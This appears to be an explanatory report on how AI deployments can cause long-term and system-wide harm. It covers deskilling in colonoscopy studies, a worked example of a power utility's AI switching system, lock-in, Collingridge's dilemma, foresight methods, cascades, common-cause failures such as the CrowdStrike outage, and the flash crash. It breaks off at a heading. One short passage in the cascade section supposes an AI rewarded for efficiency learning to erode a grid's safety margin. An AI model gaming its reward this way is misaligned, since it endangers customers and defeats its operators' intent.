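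Consider a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. If it cares only about profit, it lends to people whose scores will rise on average. Now suppose a rule requires it to lend to the same share of two groups, and fewer people in the disadvantaged group reach 80%. To comply, the bank may have to lend to people in that group with a 60% chance of repaying. Their expected change in score is

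0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15

Liu and colleagues ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The equal-lending rule lowered the black group's mean score when the bank's loss on a default was four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when the loss was ten times the profit. At the higher ratio, the bank can expect to profit only from lending to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. A different rule, which required the bank to lend to the same share of each group's members who would repay, did not lower the black group's mean score in either case.

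The same rule can therefore help or harm a group, and nobody can tell which by checking today's decisions for fairness. The model covers only a single round and assumes that people who are refused a loan lose nothing, although they can lose a house or a business as a result. Liu and colleagues also found that equal-lending rules cause a decline in fewer situations if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. A regulator could not use the simulation to reject such rules in general, but could reasonably ask a bank to estimate what happens to borrowers after the loan.

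### People lose skill or attention

In 1983 Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The handover from System A fits it closely, because dispatchers receive only the storms, which are the hardest part of the job, and no longer practise on the 18,000 easier decisions.

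People who oversee an AI agent can lose attention before they lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly confirm an agent's actions stop checking them closely. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals would teach the next version that its mistakes were acceptable.

The best-known evidence on how using AI affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths at the end of 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and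 each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, still below the rate before its introduction, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

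This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 earlier. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could lower the detection rate. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had initially been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. However, the result held after adjustment for patients' age and sex, and the later group contained more men, in whom adenomas are more common.

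In a letter responding to the study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to the word "deskilling". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can concentrate on others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. Their argument is fair for a hospital where the AI is always available and nearly always right, but less reassuring for a utility that plans to hand over its most difficult decisions. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

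A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, while the Polish study used a different measure.

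| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while the AI was on. But the trial could not rule out a substantial loss. For experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

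The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. As Pedersen and colleagues suggest, both results could be right if the loss disappears once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would matter to the utility, because System A will still be running when the storms arrive.

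Other research is more encouraging. A three-year study of 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies found that doctors with high initial detection rates kept improving at examinations without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary experience gained over three years could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI performed better later, but the study followed only six doctors. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at American veterans' hospitals, nearly 78% liked using the technology and a quarter worried about relying on it too much, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool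 boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, but its size is unknown. Evidence from colonoscopy cannot be used to estimate it for dispatchers, because they do a different job and would hand over a much larger part of their work to AI.

### Alternatives disappear

If the utility regrets buying System A after a month, it can return to manual control because its dispatchers still work there, their manuals are up to date, and the company that services the old control desks is still in business. Ten years later, returning would be much harder, even though nobody decided to make the AI system permanent. Some of the dispatchers have retired without being replaced, newer staff have never handled a routine fault by hand, and the service company has closed.

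This is lock-in, where leaving a system becomes so hard that an organisation keeps it even though it would no longer choose it. Suppose the dispatchers' error rate has risen from 2% to 5% in storms and, proportionally, from 0.5% to 1.25% in routine work. If they took back all 20,000 decisions, they would get 325 wrong, compared with 130 before the utility bought the system. With System A handling routine faults, the total is 118. The vendor could truthfully say that its system prevents 207 bad decisions a year, although the utility makes only 12 fewer than it did before buying it.

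The Polish figures are also easy to misread. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% with the AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later rates makes the AI look helpful, but the earlier rate makes that much less clear. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group had already lost some skill. To know whether a deployment has helped, an organisation needs a record of how well people performed before it began.

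Alternatives probably disappear faster when the system takes over more of the work. The Norwegian clinics could remove their AI because doctors had continued to carry out every examination themselves. The case for lock-in on a power network is based on reasoning about staffing and budgets, and no comparable trial supports it. Giving up an alternative is sometimes reasonable, as it was when offices stopped keeping typewriters. The loss matters when an organisation might have to withdraw the system quickly, for instance after finding a dangerous fault. If many organisations depend on a single supplier, they can also fail at the same time, which is a form of system damage.

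### The electricity network in later years

Now suppose that System A and the network stay the same and only the dispatchers change. They handle 2,000 storm decisions a year but no routine ones, and for lack of practice their error rate in storms rises from 2% to 5%. Nobody has measured this increase, and it is assumed here only to illustrate the mechanism.

| Bad decisions a year | At first | After loss of practice |
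|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers decide everything | 130 | 130 (they keep their practice) |
| System A decides everything | 100 | 100 |
| System A takes routine faults, dispatchers take storms | 58 | 118 |

The handover was the best arrangement at first, but it is now worse than letting System A decide everything. It becomes worse when the dispatchers' error rate in storms passes 4.1%, which is System A's own rate. If the dispatchers' rate passes 5.6%, the utility would have done better not to buy the system.

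If the dispatchers' error rate rose by 0.3 percentage points each year, the handover would lose its advantage in the eighth year and reach 118 bad decisions in the eleventh. The first ten years would bring 850 bad decisions, far more than the 580 projected from the first year's figures, but still fewer than the 1,000 from System A alone. It could therefore make sense to use the handover for a decade but not to keep it afterwards.

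Giving System A the storms as well would reduce the total from 118 to 100. It would also end the dispatchers' remaining practice and leave the utility with nobody competent to take over if the system stopped. "AI-off practice", as van de Sande and colleagues call it, may be a better response. If dispatchers took back 1,800 routine decisions a year, they would make about seven more mistakes on those decisions than System A would. If this practice kept their error rate in storms at 2%, the total would be 65 instead of 118. Practice in a simulator might achieve the same without the seven extra mistakes.

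To find the problem, the utility needed to test its dispatchers. System A's error rates never changed, so no test of the system could have revealed it. Even after 3 million simulated switching decisions, the utility would still have expected 58 bad decisions a year.

Because the assumed harm comes from lack of practice, the utility could run that test before installing the AI system. One group of dispatchers would stop making routine decisions for six months while colleagues covered, and another group would work as usual. Both would handle simulated storms without help at the beginning and end. If all decisions were independent, about 600 storm decisions from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5%. The utility would need more than that because decisions by the same person are related. It could also look for lapses of attention by having the first group supervise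 System A in a simulator during those months.

After installation, the utility could repeat the storm exercise every year and separately record how the dispatchers perform with and without the AI system, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for hospitals. Six months may be too short to reveal a slow loss of skill, and is certainly too short to show how the control room will manage once everyone who worked there before the AI system has retired.

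## Whether long-term impact can be foreseen

People can foresee some of the long-term effects of an AI system, mainly those that arise in familiar ways. They can rarely predict how large the effects will be or when they will appear. The utility's managers could guess that dispatchers who stop handling routine faults will get worse at handling storms. But the best arrangement depends on whether the dispatchers' error rate in storms exceeds 4.1%, which is much harder to forecast ten years ahead. An organisation can partly make up for poor foresight by staying able to change its approach, though this has drawbacks too.

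### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that now carries his name. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets it out as a formal argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so.
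2. Once the effects are apparent, changing the technology is slow and expensive, because so much else has come to depend on it.
3. A technology is always at one of these two stages.
4. Therefore, controlling a technology is always difficult and sometimes impossible.

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By the time the harm was obvious, decades later, those practices were hard to change.

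Croy objects to the third step, because people know something about the effects of most technologies before it is too late to act. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. Similarly, the utility's AI software is new, but engineers have long been familiar with power networks and control rooms.

### Three harms that test the argument

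Scientists foresaw the harm from climate change, but governments did little about it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, scientists have known the basic mechanism for more than a century and confirmed its potential importance two to three decades before climate change reached the political agenda. The article attributes much of the later delay to interests that opposed controls and manufactured scientific controversy. Better forecasts would not have been enough without someone who had the authority and the will to act on them.

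Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, fit Collingridge's argument much better. People thought they were harmless until the 1970s, when Molina and Rowland discovered that chlorine from them destroys the ozone layer. A careful assessor in the 1930s could have checked whether the gases were poisonous or flammable, but would have had no reason to study their effects on the upper atmosphere.

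Governments reduced the harm from car exhaust late and at a bearable cost, even though Collingridge had used the car to illustrate how hard late change is. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators acted. But it became easier to argue that controls were necessary as traffic grew, and that they were affordable as engineers improved the equipment. Tighter controls also reduced the harm from American coal power stations, which caused an estimated 23,600 deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010.

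Those figures also show the harm of late control, since the people who died before the controls took effect gained nothing from them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that catching up works only if nature does not collapse in the meantime.

The article concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does. Risks are also hard to manage when they depend on how people respond. When cars use less fuel, for instance, people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving.

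If an AI system operates a utility's circuit breaker more often, engineers can estimate the extra wear from the number of operations. They also know that people lose skills without practice, but how much they lose depends on the person. If the system harms the network in a way no one has seen before, an assessment will probably miss it.

### How the main methods work

In an impact assessment, assessors describe a system and the people it will affect, list the possible effects, judge how likely and serious each one is, and propose ways to reduce harm. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot for American veterans who are waiting to see a counsellor. A narrow assessment would cover the risk of bad advice, while a wider one would also cover the risk that managers might cite heavy use as a reason to cut face-to-face services, and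 would include a plan to track access to care.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that formal assessments of technologies and environmental projects have rarely guided decisions in advance as intended. Many shifted to easier questions or became a matter of procedure. Buckley (1991) audited environmental impact statements in Australia and found that their testable, quantified predictions were 44% accurate on average, where 100% would be exact. The effects of AI are probably harder to predict and audit than those of a mine or a dam, because they are spread across many people and institutions and have many other causes.

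Katzman and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong test for an assessment. If developers foresee a harm and prevent it, their forecast turns out to be false even though the assessment succeeded. They would instead judge assessors by their methods and by whether they acted on their findings. But a buyer also needs to know whether the assessors' warnings are reliable. One solution is to make forecasts conditional. The utility could forecast its dispatchers' error rate both with and without regular practice, then check whichever forecast applies.

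Scenario writers describe a possible future in enough detail for readers to notice problems that a checklist would miss. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which people who had engaged with such stories spread their answers fairly evenly over 17 types of harm. Among people who had not, 79.1% of the answers concerned privacy or well-being. The stories broadened the range of harms people considered, but the result does not show whether the additional harms were likely.

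Expert elicitation produces probabilities. In one version, the Delphi method, specialists answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers. This prevents the most senior specialist from deciding the group's answer, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of the specialists has.

A field trial puts a system into use on a small scale and measures what happens, as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial did. It is the only one of these methods that observes real people adapting to a real system. However, the trial has to last as long as the adaptation does, and few buyers will wait ten years for the results.

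Simulation is much faster, but the modeller has to assume how people will respond. In their lending simulation, for example, Liu and colleagues assumed how many credit-score points a borrower gains or loses. Simulation is most useful for finding out which assumptions matter. With a simple model of the control room, a modeller can calculate the error rate at which the handover stops being worthwhile, but not when the dispatchers will reach it.

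### AI agents, experts and laypeople at the Futures Wheel

The Futures Wheel is a method for mapping chains of consequences. Participants write a new development in the middle of a page and ask what happens next. They place the answers in a ring around it, ask the same question about each answer, and usually stop after three rings.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI agents and people used a foresight method on four products. From most to least mature, these were a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. The team included the app to test other researchers' suggestion that simulated futures are informative only for technologies past an early stage of development.

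The agents were six copies of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, each instructed to take a different attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks. Each agent worked separately and sorted its consequences into risks and benefits, and then a model removed the duplicates. The team ran this process 30 times for each product. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy, including 27 distinct risks, and 110 for the griefbot, including 47 distinct risks.

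The human participants were 42 experts, such as teachers for the toy and psychologists for the griefbot, and 42 laypeople. Each worked alone on one product. In each group, 24 had no help and 18 could ask an AI for suggestions. A further 170 experts then rated 110 of the risks the agents had identified, and another 120 rated 89 risks from the human participants. None of the raters knew whether a risk came from a person or an AI.

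The raters judged 103 of the agents' 110 risks to be systemic, meaning they could spread widely through markets, public health or society. Seven specialists the team consulted accepted only about three quarters. The paper gives conflicting counts for the human lists, but its averages of individual ratings allow a comparison for three of the products.

| | Agents | People alone | People with AI help |
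|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings that called the risk systemic** | | | |
| Toy | 86% | 68% | 54% |
| Griefbot | 78% | 52% | 66% |
| Assisted-dying app | 78% | 63% | 63% |
| **Average likelihood, from 1 to 5** | | | |
| Toy | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Griefbot | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Assisted-dying app | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.69 |

The agents' risks were more often systemic. According to the paper's abstract, the experts' risks seemed more likely, but in these averages, which combine experts and laypeople, the risks on the human lists were mostly not rated as more likely. Raters also thought they would need to learn more before they could engage with the agents' risks.

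Part of the agents' lead may come from their instructions. In the last round, the prompt included a request for systemic consequences and a definition of the term much like the one in the raters' instructions.

The specialists added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One was that a child might tell only the toy about being abused, and the message might never reach a school or the police. Another was electronic waste from discarded toys. None of the agents' rated risks was environmental. The specialists also rejected some of the agents' ideas. One specialist doubted that anyone could trace "a collapse of social cohesion" to griefbots.

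Fröhling and colleagues measured whether experts found the risks plausible, but did not check any of them against events. Nobody can yet check the risks of an app that does not exist, but chatbot companions are already in wide use. Even their risks would be difficult to check, because the agents were prompted to state every consequence as a present certainty. One result was that trust in mental health systems "collapses nationally", with no date, size or probability, so no one can say whether that prediction has failed.

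Long chains also make it easy to overestimate risks. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 34% chance, although the extra detail can make the story more convincing. A Futures Wheel is therefore best used as a quick way to list things to investigate. The utility's wheel might well include "dispatchers get worse at handling storms", which the managers could then test.

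### How accuracy falls with time

The best-known evidence on long-range forecasting comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Gardner, reports that their accuracy fell towards chance as the forecasts reached five years ahead.

Some subjects remain predictable for longer than others. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than, say, election results.

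These studies concern states, so they cannot give an error rate for forecasts about AI. They suggest separating the parts of a question that change slowly from the rest. The utility knows how old its dispatchers are, so it can predict fairly well how many will retire within ten years, but it has much less idea how quickly the rest will lose their skill.

Suppose the managers expect the dispatchers' error rate in storms to rise from 2% by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year. With System A handling routine faults, the forecasts would be as follows.

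| | Dispatchers' error rate in storms | Total bad decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 2.1% to 2.5% | 60 to 68 |
| After 5 years | 2.5% to 4.5% | 68 to 108 |
| After 10 years | 3% to 7% | 78 to 158 |

System A would make 100 bad decisions a year if it decided everything, and dispatchers alone would make 130. The handover is clearly the best of the three options after one year, but after ten it could be the best or the worst, so the forecast doesn't help in choosing between them.

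### Staying able to change course

Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised making decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that many writers cite the dilemma but neglect other remedies he proposed, such as keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few large ones.

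The utility could follow this advice by deploying System A in stages. At first the system would only propose actions. It would then operate the switches in one district, and later handle routine faults everywhere. Before each stage, the managers would write down which results would stop the expansion and who would make that decision.

They would also need an exit plan that states who would take over, what equipment they would use and how long the change would take. The utility would have to rehearse the exit and keep enough dispatchers in practice to carry it out, because a written plan is not enough if they have lost their skill.

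People who benefit from a system tend to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters made this argument about fisheries, where political pressure leads to optimistic estimates of how many fish it is safe to catch. Choosing an indicator and fixing its limit beforehand makes it harder to interpret evidence this way.

For the utility, the yearly storm exercise could supply one. If the dispatchers faced 600 simulated decisions and the limit was set at 4.1%, or about 25 errors, dispatchers whose true error rate was 4.1% would still pass about half the time by chance. If the managers acted at 18 errors instead, they would detect that rate more than nine times in ten, but they would also raise a false alarm in about 6% of years if the true rate was still 2%. Because errors by the same person are related, the real test would be somewhat less reliable.

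Some useful indicators lie outside the organisation. Dai and colleagues (2026) found that talk of emotional dependence rose sharply on an online forum about ChatGPT nearly six months before the mainstream media reported it. Complaints from repair crews might give the utility a similar early warning.

### The value of waiting

Staying flexible matters most before a step that nobody can undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to build on a natural area. People who preserve the land can still build later, but they cannot restore it once they have built. When better information is on its way, preserving the land has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, because people can use that information when they decide whether to build.

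The utility faces a similar choice about its dispatchers' practice. With the handover, the network has 58 bad decisions a year if the dispatchers keep their skill without practice, 118 if they lose it, and 65 if they regularly take back some routine work. Suppose ending this practice is irreversible, because the instructors would leave and the utility would scrap the manual desks. The managers think there is a 10% chance that dispatchers without practice would lose their skill, and they can find out within a year by testing a small group. For simplicity, the example covers only two years and assumes that any loss of skill appears at once.

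| Plan | Bad decisions if skill holds (90%) | Bad decisions if skill falls (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End practice now | 58 + 58 = 116 | 118 + 118 = 236 | 128 |
| Keep practice for both years | 65 + 65 = 130 | 65 + 65 = 130 | 130 |
| Keep practice for a year, then decide | 65 + 58 = 123 | 65 + 65 = 130 | 123.7 |

If the managers compared only the plans that settle everything today, they would end practice now, since 128 is less than 130. Waiting for the test result is better than either plan. It leads to seven extra bad decisions in the first year but avoids a 10% chance of a much larger, permanent loss.

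This advantage depends on the test being informative and on the decision to end practice being irreversible. If the managers learned nothing from the test, waiting a year before ending practice would bring the expected total to 129, slightly worse than ending it at once. If they could restart practice after a bad year, ending it now would be the best plan, with an expected total of 122.7.

Waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing the skill is above about 6%, so the managers do not need an accurate long-range forecast. They only have to judge whether the chance is above or below that level.

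### Objections to going slowly

Croy argues that Collingridge's advice requires foresight that Collingridge himself thought impossible. Nobody in 1908 could have predicted air pollution from cars, so nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. A developer cannot tell how much to spend on being able to correct mistakes without some idea of how serious they will be, and they might turn out to be trivial.

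This is a good objection to staying flexible about everything. The utility can put a price on its dispatchers' practice only because it already suspects a particular harm. For harms no one has imagined, it can at best keep a general ability to go back, without knowing whether the expense is justified. Croy makes the more modest proposal that at least some of the alternatives people are developing should be easy to correct.

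**Delay can also harm people.** If the utility postponed System A for a year, it would have 130 bad decisions instead of 58, and some of the extra 72 could injure people. Croy notes that when a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach can be just as reasonable. The existing technology may also be more dangerous than the new one. By the estimates in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, American coal power stations killed about three times as many people in 2010 as the Chernobyl nuclear accident will kill in total.

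The objection is strongest against postponing a deployment altogether. Keeping the dispatchers in practice leads to seven extra bad decisions a year, about a tenth as many as going without the system would. The managers can therefore start using System A soon and delay only irreversible steps, such as scrapping the manual desks.

**Pilot trials miss the effects of scale.** A trial in a district with a tenth of the network would include only about 200 storm decisions a year, so collecting 600 would take three years. Even a long trial would leave out some effects, such as traffic jams that form only when most drivers follow the same app. In the utility's pilot, experienced dispatchers from other districts could still step in, and the company that services the manual desks would still have a reason to stay in business.

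Expanding in small steps makes each stage more like the one before it, so the evidence from earlier stages is more relevant. But some experienced dispatchers remain available until the whole network has switched over, so no earlier stage can show how the control room will manage without them. The utility should keep its manual desks and training programme running well past the full switchover.

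## What it means to damage a wider system

Manual control desks help a utility recover from a failed AI system only if the network around them still works. System damage is a loss of function in the wider system, beyond the task the AI system was doing. For the switching system, the wider system includes the power lines, the dispatchers, neighbouring utilities, and the hospitals and water companies that use the electricity.

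Damage can happen in three ways. A failure can spread from one part to the next, a single fault can disable many parts at once, or parts that all work as designed can produce a harmful result together.

### What counts as system damage

Suppose an AI system misreads a scan, and a patient dies of a tumour that a radiologist would have noticed. This failure is severe but local, because the hospital can still treat everyone else. It would become system damage if the hospital had to set aside all its recent scans because nobody knew which others were wrong, and surgeons postponed unrelated operations.

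Suppose the switching system opens the wrong switch on a quiet night, and power reaches every customer by another route. This is one of the system's 100 bad decisions a year. The network still functions, but it has lost a spare route. Until someone closes the switch, the network is in a hazardous state, in which one more fault could black out a district.

A correct command can do more damage than either of these errors. For example, AI systems at 50 utilities might each forecast a small shortage on a hot afternoon and order 100 megawatts from a shared network that has 1,000 to spare. Any one of these orders would be right by itself, but together they would come to 5,000 megawatts, and the shortage would spread to everyone.

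| | Did an AI system err? | Serious harm? | System damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal misdiagnosis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong but harmless switching command | Yes | No | No |
| Correct order from all 50 utilities at once | No | Probably | Yes |

Many small failures differ from system damage even when they add up to as much harm. If each of the 100 bad decisions left 10,000 customers without power for an extra hour, the yearly total would be 1 million customer-hours. A one-hour blackout of the whole network of 1 million customers would have the same total. But in the blackout, water pumps and telephone masts would stop everywhere, every hospital would need its generator at the same time, and no district would still have power to restart the others.

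The term describes a kind of harm and doesn't indicate how serious it is. A hotel chain that cannot take bookings for a day has suffered system damage, but most people would consider a misdiagnosis worse. Applying the definition also requires judgement about which systems and functions count and how long a loss must last. A utility could settle this beforehand by treating any event that cuts off more than 100,000 customers for over an hour as system damage.

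### How "systemic risk" differs

The meaning of "systemic risk" varies, though the term suggests a risk of system damage. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), it comes from finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire system or market. The paper extends the term to any combination of people and technology, and includes slow harms such as growing political polarisation.

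The European Union's AI Act limits "systemic risk" to risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, but includes serious effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights that can spread at scale. Under this definition, a small model trained only to operate switches could black out a region without posing a systemic risk. A chatbot that helped someone make a weapon could pose one, even if every organisation using the chatbot kept working normally.

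### Cascades

A cascade is a sequence in which one part's failure overloads other parts or sends false data to them, and they then fail too. Suppose three power lines supply a district. Each can carry 40 megawatts and is carrying 30. A switching error takes one line out of service, and its load shifts to the other two, which now carry 45 each. Protective equipment disconnects both before they overheat. The district loses all 90 megawatts, although the error itself removed only 30.

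If n lines each carry a load L, the loss of one leaves each of the others with

n × L / (n − 1)

With three lines that can each carry 40 megawatts, the network survives the loss of one as long as L is no more than about 26.7. If each line is carrying 26 megawatts when one fails, the other two rise to 39 and no customer notices. If each is carrying 27, the other two would have to carry 40.5, and the whole district goes dark. A 4% increase in load is enough to turn no damage into the worst possible damage, so the harm an error did in a test is a poor guide to the harm it would do on a busier day.

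An AI system can also remove the safety margin without making an error. If the utility rewards it for using the lines efficiently, it may learn to run them at 30 megawatts instead of 26, which saves money every day until a line fails.

Automation can also help stop a cascade. If the control room cuts off customers using 10 megawatts before the two overloaded lines disconnect, each line carries 40 megawatts and the other customers keep their power. A dispatcher or software has to choose those customers in time, and software is faster.

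Wrong information can spread in a similar way, even through programs that correctly process the data they receive. If the switching system records a live line as dead, the scheduling software may send a repair crew to it, and a hospital may stay on its generator because the public outage map shows an outage.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts at once for one shared reason. Suppose 50 utilities each have a 1% chance of a severe failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more utilities fail in the same year is

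Σ C(50, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 10 to k = 50

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k utilities out of 50. The result is about 7 in 100 billion, so such a year would come about once in 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe.

Now suppose all 50 use the same AI model, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that a fault in the model makes them all fail. Each utility's remaining risk, about 0.9% a year, comes from other causes.

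| | Independent failures | With a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a given utility fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Chance of ten or more in a year | 7 in 100 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

The shared fault makes a mass failure about 14 million times as likely, yet nobody could detect it from the average. It makes the ordinary record look slightly better, because fewer years contain any failure. Pooling the experience of fifty utilities doesn't help much, because they provide 50 trials a year of their independent failures but only one of the fault they share. By the rule of three, they would need 3,000 years without a shared failure to show that its yearly chance is below 0.1%.

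Recovery is also harder when all 50 utilities fail at once. Utilities often lend each other repair crews after a bad storm, but in this case each needs its own crews at home.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 shows how quickly a wider system can be damaged. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows computers, which then crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of the affected machines belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. These organisations had little in common besides the software, and a spare computer was no protection if it ran the same software.

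CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. The common-cause failure then led to a cascade at Delta Air Lines, whose crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the changes. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The computers had crashed because of an ordinary programming error in a routine update, which CrowdStrike sent to all customers at about the same time. If it had sent the update to 1% of customers first, most of the damage would probably never have happened. The company has since adopted staged releases. An AI vendor that updates the same model at 50 utilities overnight would be taking a similar risk.

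### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of failures can suggest a common cause even when none exists. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes seven outages within a week.

| Date in November 2026 | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft email and workplace tools | A failure during a server upgrade, which the company traced to a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
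| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network, grounding flights nationwide for over four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase transactions | A software bug |
| 16 | United Airlines departures | A system outage |
| 17 | Apple's music, app and support services | An internal update |
| 17 | Marriott sign-ins | A technical issue |
| 17 | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Problems during scheduled maintenance |

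The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The five companies also said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage. A cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident.

Whether seven outages in a week is surprising depends on how often they normally happen. If notable outages occur independently at an average of two a week, a week with seven or more comes about once in four years. If the average is one a week, such a week comes less than once in 200 years. The average depends on what counts as notable, and journalists are probably more likely to report a hotel chain's sign-in problems a few days after flights across the country have stopped. The cluster is therefore weak evidence of a shared fault, and the separate explanations are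 evidence against one.

Some outages may be indirectly connected to AI. In October, AI tools helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that this patching had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. Installing an urgent fix is usually right for each organisation, and waiting would have left them all open to the same attack. But when thousands install fixes in the same few weeks, some of their systems will fail together, much as the 50 utilities' orders caused a shortage.

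### Harm from parts that work

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss, an event known as the flash crash. According to American regulators, an investment fund was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. Prices began to recover after the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

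Each program was doing roughly what its owners wanted. The example is imperfect, because prosecutors later alleged that a British trader's deceptive orders had contributed to the crash, and the trader pleaded guilty to placing orders without intending to fill them. But the feedback between volume and selling didn't depend on those orders.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that accidents can happen when components that have not failed interact unsafely. Testing each component by itself would not reveal the problem. Something similar could happen in electricity markets. Darius and colleagues constructed a smart-grid scenario in which AI trading agents follow each other's behaviour and make energy prices volatile.

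### Monoculture

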